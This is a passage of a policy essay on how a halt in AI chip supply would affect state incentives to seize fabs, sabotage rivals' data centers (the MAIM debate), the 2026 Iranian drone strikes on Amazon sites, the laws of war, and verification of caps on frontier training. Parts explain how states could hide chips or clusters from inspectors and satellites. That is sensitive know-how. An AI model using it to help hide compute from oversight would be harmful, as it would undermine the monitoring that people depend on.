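The occupied factories that Liberman studied mostly ran on coal, steel and labor from territory that Germany controlled. A factory that makes AI chips needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and a constant supply of spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the factories' dependence on foreign equipment and supplies supports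 his claim.

Oil fields are much easier to restart than advanced fabs. The Dutch sabotaged their oil fields in the Indies before the Japanese arrived in 1942, and Japanese crews had many wells pumping again within months. If China captured an advanced fab intact, it would probably need years to replace the foreign inputs, and the fab's chips might be several generations old by then. Liberman's argument fits Taiwan's older fabs better, because China can make or maintain more of the equipment they use.

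Because a captured fab would be costly to run, a state is unlikely to invade Taiwan mainly for its AI chips. Beijing claimed the island long before TSMC existed and could still go to war for other reasons. The cost of running a fab also wouldn't deter a state that only wanted to stop its rival from getting chips, since it could destroy the fab. It could likewise destroy a rival's data centers rather than capture them.

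### Which lessons apply to chips

Unlike oil, chips can be used repeatedly. Japan expected to use up its oil in about two years even without a wider war, but a country cut off from new chips would probably still have most of its old ones after that long. Its researchers could also keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Its government would therefore have much more time to negotiate than Japan had, although its rival may be pulling ahead.

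Chips also come from factories, so a country that loses its supply can build fabs, whereas a country that loses its oil supply can't create an oil field. A worldwide chip shortage ends when enough new fabs open. According to *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book on oil wars, a state will start a war for oil only if it believes that its survival is at stake, has a neighbor it can defeat, and has tried every other way of getting what it needs. As long as new fabs are on the way, few governments short of chips will have run out of alternatives.

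China has been under American chip controls since 2022 and has not gone to war over them. It has bought weaker chips, smuggled and rented better ones, and restricted its exports of rare earths. This is encouraging, but China lost only part of its chip supply, and its own chip industry was growing. A complete cut-off that Beijing expected to be permanent would be closer to the oil embargo Japan faced in 1941.

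Belief in resource wars could also help cause one. Meierding warns that governments that expect others to fight for oil may hoard it and restrict trade, which makes it harder for others to buy. Governments could do the same with chips well before anyone threatened to invade. If a state cuts off a rival, it can reduce the danger by publishing realistic conditions for resuming sales and honoring them, because a government that expects to buy chips again has a reason to wait.

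## Why a rival's existing AI data centers could become targets

A state that can't buy or make more AI chips can still improve its position by destroying some of its rival's chips. This achieves little while chip factories are running, because new chips soon make up for the loss, but the loss lasts if production halts.

Suppose a state has 100 units of compute and expects its stock to triple every year, which means deliveries of 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. An attack destroys half of its chips but doesn't affect deliveries.

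| | Without the attack | After the attack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the attack | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| One year later, deliveries continuing | 300 | 250 | 17% |
| Two years later, deliveries continuing | 900 | 850 | 6% |
| One or two years later, no deliveries | 100 | 50 | 50% |

While deliveries continue,

*shortfall after t years = share of chips lost ÷ 3^t*

After one year the state is about two months behind where it would have been, and after two years it is less than three weeks behind. These figures assume that the state has working data centers for the new chips. If the attack also wrecked the buildings and their power supply, some of the new chips would go unused, so an attack in normal times could do more lasting harm than the table shows.

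A halt in chip supply also weakens the commitment problem that usually motivates a preventive attack, because the balance of compute shifts much more slowly when nobody gets new chips.

### When an attack would pay

Suppose state A holds 70 units and state B holds 10, roughly the American and Chinese shares of the world's compute. If neither can get new chips, A's lead stays at seven to one. B could destroy half of A's chips and cut the lead to 3.5 to one for as long as the halt lasted. But B has no reason to hurry, because A isn't pulling ahead and the attack would work just as well a year later. B is also very vulnerable to retaliation, since A could restore its lead by destroying only 5 of B's units. So a halt that hits both sides probably does more to discourage an attack than to encourage one.

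A halt in chip supply might not remove B's reason to attack A's data centers if B's leaders believed that A's existing chips were enough to build an AI that could dominate everyone else. Training methods would keep improving during the halt, and A could test more of them than B could, so power would continue to shift somewhat toward A. B would then have a reason to attack soon, and the attack would have lasting effects.

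If A still gets new chips and B doesn't, B has much more to fear. If A's stock triples each year, its lead grows from seven to one to 21 to one after a year and 63 to one after two. Destroying half of A's current chips would hardly help, because the lead would still reach 17.5 to one and then 59.5 to one. Stopping A's deliveries would hold the lead at seven to one. B therefore has a strong motive for a preventive attack, but much more reason to attack the fabs than the data centers. A could do lasting damage to B's chips but has little reason to while it is pulling ahead.

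The side that keeps making chips could also be the weaker one. If Taiwan's fabs stopped and Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, China's share of the world's compute would rise by less than two percentage points in a year. A shift that small would be a weak reason to start a war, though Washington would worry more if it expected Chinese output to grow quickly.

The calming effect fades when one side's chip supply will soon return well before the other's. If A's suppliers will reopen in a year and B's in three, B can foresee a large shift in the balance and has limited time to act before it. But data centers also become less useful targets as new supply approaches. Destroying 35 of A's units four years before deliveries resumed would deprive A of 140 unit-years of computing, while the same attack six months before would deprive it of 17.5. B would again gain more by attacking the reopening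 fabs. Data centers would be the better target only if B thought that a lead of a few months could decide the competition.

Attacks on the scale of these examples may not be possible. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. An 11 percent loss would reduce A's seven-to-one lead to about 6.2 to one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

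Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would threaten each other's AI projects even without a chip shortage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might be able to disarm its rivals, who couldn't rely on its promises not to. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government knows this, so none would openly try to build superintelligence.

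MAIM works by threatening to stop an AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. States would escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) ranks destroying data centers or chip supply chains among the most extreme steps, and notes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's projects.

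To make the standoff safer, the proposal would have governments discuss which projects they couldn't tolerate, allow some inspection, build data centers away from cities, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance.

### The critics and the replies

Critics doubt that governments could tell when a rival was close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Governments could just as easily miss real progress, because satellite photographs don't show new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although US agencies had watched Chinese AI for years. Spying closely enough to avoid such surprises could also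 let a state steal its rival's methods, so the rival would see the spying as part of the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they now have no interest in. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race, calls this reasoning circular. It argues that a state needs a credible threat of punishment to get inspections, but can't make that threat credible without the visibility inspections would provide.

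MIRI also objects to the red line Hendrycks has suggested, which is AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. It argues that a rival may have very little time to react by then, and that companies will get there in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid. That comparison seems weaker than they suggest, because everyone can tell when a power grid has failed.

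Other objections are about whether sabotage would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its data centers, move training to other sites, spread a training run over many of them or put them underground. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI reports that American and Chinese players in two tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. Two exercises are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a growing chip supply, which would let each side replace what it lost.

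Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would take money and time that a racing state wants for research. They also argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is useful even if it only delays a project, because governments gain time to negotiate. They add that a powerful state could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years, which would itself cause a supply crisis.

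The objection with the highest stakes is that attacking a data center could lead to nuclear war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than attack a data center. If so, their threat to attack isn't credible. Mazarr worries more that leaders would carry out such a threat by mistake, in what he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that having no agreed steps for escalation would be worse, because frightened states might go straight to preventive war.

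*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same programs and each conclude that it would win a war. In a crisis, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make both quick to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing and describes it as most plausible when the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others.

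### How a halt would change the argument

Both sides of this debate assumed that the supply of chips would keep growing. In a halt, the claim that sabotage only delays a project is much weaker, because the victim can't replace what it lost. If B wants to narrow A's lead, destroying half of A's chips works for as long as the halt lasts, but if B wants to keep A from ever reaching some dangerous level of AI, the attack may delay A for a much shorter time. If training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, A would need only eight months to make up for losing half of its chips and 16 months for losing three-quarters, although having fewer chips would probably slow its research.

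Sabotage that interrupts a training run without damaging the chips delays the victim whether or not chip factories are running. An attack that wrecked one cluster might have been a warning in 2026, when the owner could order more chips, but in a halt it would permanently remove part of a country's computing power and give the victim more reason to retaliate. A halt would therefore widen the gap between the mildest and harshest steps on the ladder.

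Intelligence agencies could track chips more easily because they would no longer have to keep up with millions of new ones a year. A government that wanted to train a much larger model would have to take chips away from other uses, and foreign customers might notice their cloud services getting worse. This would suit the kind of red line that MIRI prefers, which is based on how much compute a state gathers in one place rather than on what its models can do. It would also make a merger of AI companies more dangerous, because such a red line would forbid them from pooling their compute. But almost all remaining progress would come from better algorithms, which are the hardest part to observe, so governments might know precisely how many chips a rival had and still badly misjudge what it could do with them.

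A halt in chip supply would also change the alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each disperse, conceal and protect its own so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Dispersal would be more valuable in a halt because no one could replace lost chips, but the difficulty it adds to large training runs would also be a greater drawback. If a state concealed too many of its chips, its rival would lose the reassurance of being able to count them easily.

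Security specialists already take the threat seriously. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked as most important a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a national strategy is not one of those services.

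### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, early in the Iran war, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, at first said only that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media. The fire department shut off power to the data center, including its generators.

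A day later, Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and that another had landed near the one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

The outage affected banks, businesses and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several payment and trading apps went down or slowed. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that these services were soon running again. It restored its own website by moving to another AWS region and recovering the missing data from local copies. Customers with backups elsewhere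 could recover within days, although repairing the buildings would take longer.

Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept getting longer. In March, it warned of a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April, with a ceasefire in effect, it expected to need several more months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that the company urged customers to move everything they could to other regions.

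In mid-September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). A zone is one or more data centers kept separate from other zones so that a fault in one doesn't affect the rest. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only in the damaged UAE zone, and that damage to several zones in Bahrain had left the whole region effectively offline. Separating zones protects well against fires and power cuts, but less well against an attacker, who can hit several at once.

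Iran's state-controlled Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The US military uses AWS, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military didn't say whether the strikes had affected its operations. Amazon described a nearby drone strike, but *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down.

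About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the American companies it considered legitimate targets in the Gulf, and then threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data center in the UAE. It carried out neither threat. Clancy and Naugle still conclude that large, expensive data centers are vulnerable to cheap long-range drones.

The strikes show that a state at war will attack commercial data centers and that a few hits can close them for more than half a year. They are not evidence that chip scarcity makes such attacks more likely, because the reported losses were in ordinary cloud services and Iran's stated reason was military. They do suggest that the table of lost chips is optimistic about recovery in normal times. Six months after the strikes, Amazon still had no date for reopening. It planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so a lack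 of money is unlikely to explain the delay. By then the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The laws of war protect civilian property unless it becomes a military objective. Article 52 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives the main definition. An object qualifies if both its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most governments treat this definition as binding on everyone.

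A data center that runs an army's targeting software meets the first condition, whoever owns it, but one that serves only banks and delivery apps doesn't. The US government interprets the condition more broadly than most governments do. It also counts industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, which could include a cloud company whose taxes and exports help pay for the war.

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The law of war allows an attack on such a building if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The attacker must still take feasible care to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must also consider the later effects of an outage,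 such as a hospital losing its patient records.

Attackers must also do what they reasonably can to check that a target is military before they strike. If Fars described Iran's motive accurately, Iran hit the Bahrain site partly to find out what the site was used for, when it should have tried to establish that first.

A cluster that is training a general-purpose model is harder to classify. A cluster's purpose includes its intended future use, so one training a model for an air force could be a lawful target before the model is finished. But the military advantage from destroying a cluster has to be definite. The possibility that a commercial model will help an army in two years probably isn't enough.

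These rules apply once a war has begun. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and few governments accept that self-defense covers a threat that may be years away. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A missile strike on a rival's AI project, the most violent version of MAIM, would face the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people see training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data center as outrageous, so opinion would have to change a great deal.

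A chip shortage would bring more commercial data centers within the definition of a military objective. If a government used priority orders or a call-up contract to put military work on civilian clusters, those clusters would become lawful targets while the work lasted, and perhaps as soon as the government had firm plans to use them. Concentrating the military work at a few sites would keep the others from becoming lawful targets. Under the protocol, defenders should separate military and civilian sites in this way where feasible.

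### Taiwan's fabs in a war

Some American strategists have proposed destroying TSMC's fabs if China invades Taiwan, or threatening to do so. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris made the best-known version of the argument in 2021 in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs, so that an invasion would deprive China of chips its economy needs. Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. When a member of Congress mentioned the idea of blowing them up that May, Taiwan's defense minister replied that its armed forces would not tolerate it.

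Like MAIM, the threat works only if the other side believes it. Taiwan's leaders would be destroying their country's most valuable industry while they still hoped to win the war. If the United States destroyed that industry without their consent, it would be attacking the partner it had come to defend. Discussing the threat in advance also gives people in Taiwan a reason to doubt what the Americans are protecting.

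Destroying Taiwan's fabs would deny China little, because a captured fab would be so hard to run. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, made this point in 2022 when he dismissed the idea. If ASML can disable its machines remotely, destroying the fabs would deny China even less. The best argument for destroying them is that China could otherwise study the equipment, hire some of the engineers and eventually restart the older lines, which would be a real but slow gain.

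China's military might have its own reason to stop production at Taiwan's fabs. If Beijing believed that new chips from Taiwan were steadily widening the American lead, it would be in B's position while A still had supply, and would gain more from hitting factories than data centers. But this would also cut off chips that China's own economy badly needs.

Whether the fabs were disabled or destroyed would affect the risk to data centers long after the fighting. If TSMC could restart within six months of a ceasefire, few data centers would be worth attacking to destroy their chips. If it had to rebuild over four years or more, A would lose eight times as much computing from an attack on its clusters before new chips arrived. Anyone who had destroyed the fabs to keep them from China would therefore also have made American data centers much more valuable targets.

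## Whether shortage helps or hinders agreement on limits to frontier training

Fear for their data centers could also push governments toward an agreement. The usual proposal would cap the computing a developer may use to train one model, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily judge what an unfinished model will be able to do. A halt in chip supply would change how much each government gives up by accepting a cap and how much it could gain by cheating.

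### Why a halt might help

People who favor racing to build advanced AI often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe in order to criticize it. In this dilemma, two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back than if both raced.

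A halt could make racing alone less rewarding, since a state that broke the cap couldn't buy chips to extend its lead. If the payoff from racing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, each state would do best to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. If it expected the other to race, it would still race too, because racing would yield 2 and holding back would yield nothing. The two would therefore need some way to check on each other.

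A chip shortage can make a cap on frontier training easier to agree to only if both states are short of chips and expect to stay short for some time. Even then, they would give something up if the cap kept them from merging AI companies to train a larger model. A cap that prevented nothing would require no sacrifice, but it would also serve no purpose.

A shortage would also make chips easier to count, because inspectors could check the same list every year instead of following millions of new chips to data centers. But chips wear out, and a government could report working chips as broken and hide them. If 5 percent of 20 million chips failed each year, inspectors would need to see a million broken chips annually.

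Both governments might also want to give each other less reason to attack. A state has less need to sabotage its rival's clusters if it can see that the rival isn't training a dangerous model. But an attacker could also use a complete register of chips to locate them.

### Why it might hinder

Hidden chips would matter for longer if the chip supply halted. Suppose a state hides chips equal to 5 percent of its rival's compute. If the rival's stock triples every year, the hidden chips equal less than 2 percent of it after one year and about half a percent after two. In a halt, they stay at 5 percent. But the state can't easily add to them, so it has to hide enough before inspectors make their first list.

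Governments might also care more about relative gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula in 1988:

*value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)*

Here *k* measures how much a state minds its rival gaining more. Suppose a cap is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is 0.5, Washington values the deal at 0.5 (2 − 0.5 × 3) and signs. If *k* is 1, Washington values it at −1 (2 − 1 × 3) and refuses a deal that would have benefited both.

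A halt in chip supply could raise *k*, because a state that fell behind couldn't catch up by buying more chips. It could also lower *k*, because neither side could use a small advantage in chips to get a bigger one. The first effect would probably be stronger if leaders thought the existing chips were enough to win.

Negotiators can make up for unequal gains by adding something else to the deal, such as export licenses for rare earths. They can also look for terms that each side likes for its own reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) finds that successful agreements served disarmament, stability and advantage at once. A cap on frontier training might let Washington keep most of its lead while preventing that lead from growing, which would benefit Beijing.

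In a shortage, priority orders and mergers would move secret military projects onto commercial clusters, making limits on training harder to negotiate. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the underlying dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*: governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. If military and civilian projects share a cluster, inspectors can't check one without seeing the other. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military work at a few declared sites and opening the rest to inspectors.

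A shortage caused by a blockade of Taiwan would destroy far more trust between the United States and China than one caused by an earthquake. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if the United States treats AI only as something to deny to China, Beijing will see American safety standards as possible tools of exclusion. Export bans during a shortage would strengthen that suspicion.

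### What inspectors would see

Good monitoring can partly replace trust, but governments often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors there would have learned how his guards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

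Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

*[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c*

where *p* is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that the other side detects it before it succeeds, *S* is what the state loses if the deal ends, *G* is its gain from success, and *c* is the cost of cheating. Suppose *S* is 40 and *c* is 2.

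| | Chance of success (*p*) | Gain from success (*G*) | Detection chance needed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply growing | 20% | 100 | 31% |
| Halt, cheating gains more | 20% | 150 | 63% |
| Halt, cheating gains more but succeeds half as often | 10% | 150 | 25% |

If a halt in chip supply only made cheating more valuable, inspectors would have to be twice as good at catching it. But the halt would also make it harder to build a secret cluster, because the stock of chips would be fixed, and inspectors might then need to catch fewer cheats than before. The figures are invented, but they show why the number of chips a state has hidden before it signs an agreement matters so much.

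Monitoring good enough to catch cheating may reveal too much. An inspector in a data center might notice weak points in its power supply, learn how a company trains its models, or find out which military agencies use it. A shortage that put more military work in commercial data centers would make inspections riskier for the host.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections at far fewer places. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Data centers would need a similar way to verify compliance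 without revealing sensitive information.

### Registers, inspections and meters

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI and divide the work into three tasks:

- following new chips from the factory to a registered data center
- finding existing chips that their owners haven't declared
- making sure that nobody uses registered chips for a forbidden training run

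A halt would make the first task much easier, since inspectors would only have to watch the few factories still working. They could also limit their search for undeclared chips to the start, because few new ones could reach a hidden site afterward. Watching what registered chips do would be about as hard as before.

The most detailed plan for limiting frontier training is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). Owners would move their chips into monitored data centers, and inspectors would measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. The treaty could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less data exchange, so a speed limit could block training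 and still let models answer questions.

Inspectors could also rerun part of a job that a company had declared and compare the results. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) discuss this method and ways to exempt data centers whose chips are too few or too weak for large training runs. They warn that such exemptions may become unsafe as developers get better at training one model across many small clusters. If inspectors still can't tell what a data center is doing, they can have its owner switch it off and check that it stays off.

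Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which had looked only for large sites, had found the buildings for only about 15 percent of all the chips.

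Satellites can usually spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. In one test, an image-reading program detected every site above that size and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government could deliberately hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

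Whether a cluster of that size matters depends on the cap. The proposals that specify one range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations per training run. The time a hidden cluster needs to reach the cap is

*cap ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)*

An H100 might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Cap (operations) | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 | 100,000 |
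|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the highest cap, but not the lowest. The cap would also have to fall over time. If better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, that compute would fall by a factor of 64 during a four-year halt. A cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^25 to keep the same models out of reach, and 10,000 hidden H100s could do that much training in about 45 days. Progress might slow without new chips for experiments, but a fixed number of hidden chips would still become more dangerous every year.

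### Battleships in 1922

A shortage of money helped bring about the best-known arms limit of the 1920s. Britain had large debts from the First World War, Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on its navy, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had approved in 1916. In February 1922 these three countries, along with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped most construction of battleships for ten years. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

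Coe and Vaynman argue that the agreement covered battleships but not armies or aircraft because spies could count battleships without anyone's permission. The ships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Saving money doesn't explain the difference, since armies and aircraft were expensive too.

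Ten years later, a shortage of money did not lead to agreement. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, during the Depression, and tried to limit land and air forces as well. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany complied. Britain resisted them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. Other disputes also hurt the talks, especially Germany's demand for equal treatment, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference in October 1933. Still, the contrast suggests that a shortage of money helps governments agree only when they can also check on each other.

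Large AI clusters, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and easy to see. Small clusters are more like the aircraft factories.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so countries competed to build more of them until another treaty in 1930 closed much of that gap. Many Japanese naval officers resented having to accept 60 percent of the American allowance. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. A year later, Japan began building the giant battleship *Yamato*, whose true size American and British intelligence failed to discover.

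Leaving the treaty didn't help Japan for long, because the United States could build far more ships. By 1941 Japan's leaders expected the size of their fleet relative to the American one to fall to half the treaty ratio they had found humiliating. A weaker state may gain more from a cap than its officials admit, and this could apply to China while American companies are getting most of the new chips.

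### Sharing information about grain

Governments can also share information without accepting limits. In 2011, after two food price crises, the G20 created the Agricultural Market Information System. Its members share data on supplies of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and a forum of senior officials can meet when markets look dangerous. The members kept their right to ban exports.

When drought ruined much of the American maize crop in 2012, prices reached record highs, but the major exporters didn't repeat the bans of 2007–08. The information system may have helped, though plentiful rice surely did too. The system didn't prevent the bans of 2022, and its data on stocks are incomplete, partly because China keeps the size of its grain reserves secret.

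A similar system for chips would be much easier to negotiate than a training cap. It could publish how many AI chips each factory was making and when damaged plants were likely to reopen, making governments less likely to mistake an accident for hoarding. If governments later agreed to a cap, inspectors could also use this data to start a register.

### Where talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China were talking about AI, but not about limiting training. At their May summit in Beijing, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. The Cairo Review says the talks were considered mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks for what they would reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities.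 If those officials' hopes indicate how Washington would use inspections, Beijing has the worry that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Trump showed little interest in going further. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is".

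By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

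Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they favored "minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described a more specific agreement that people must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he expected competition to continue regardless, and that the leaders would meet again in Miami in mid-December.

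Another proposal came on November 23, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China might prefer this route. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

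On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as they showed their safeguards worked. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

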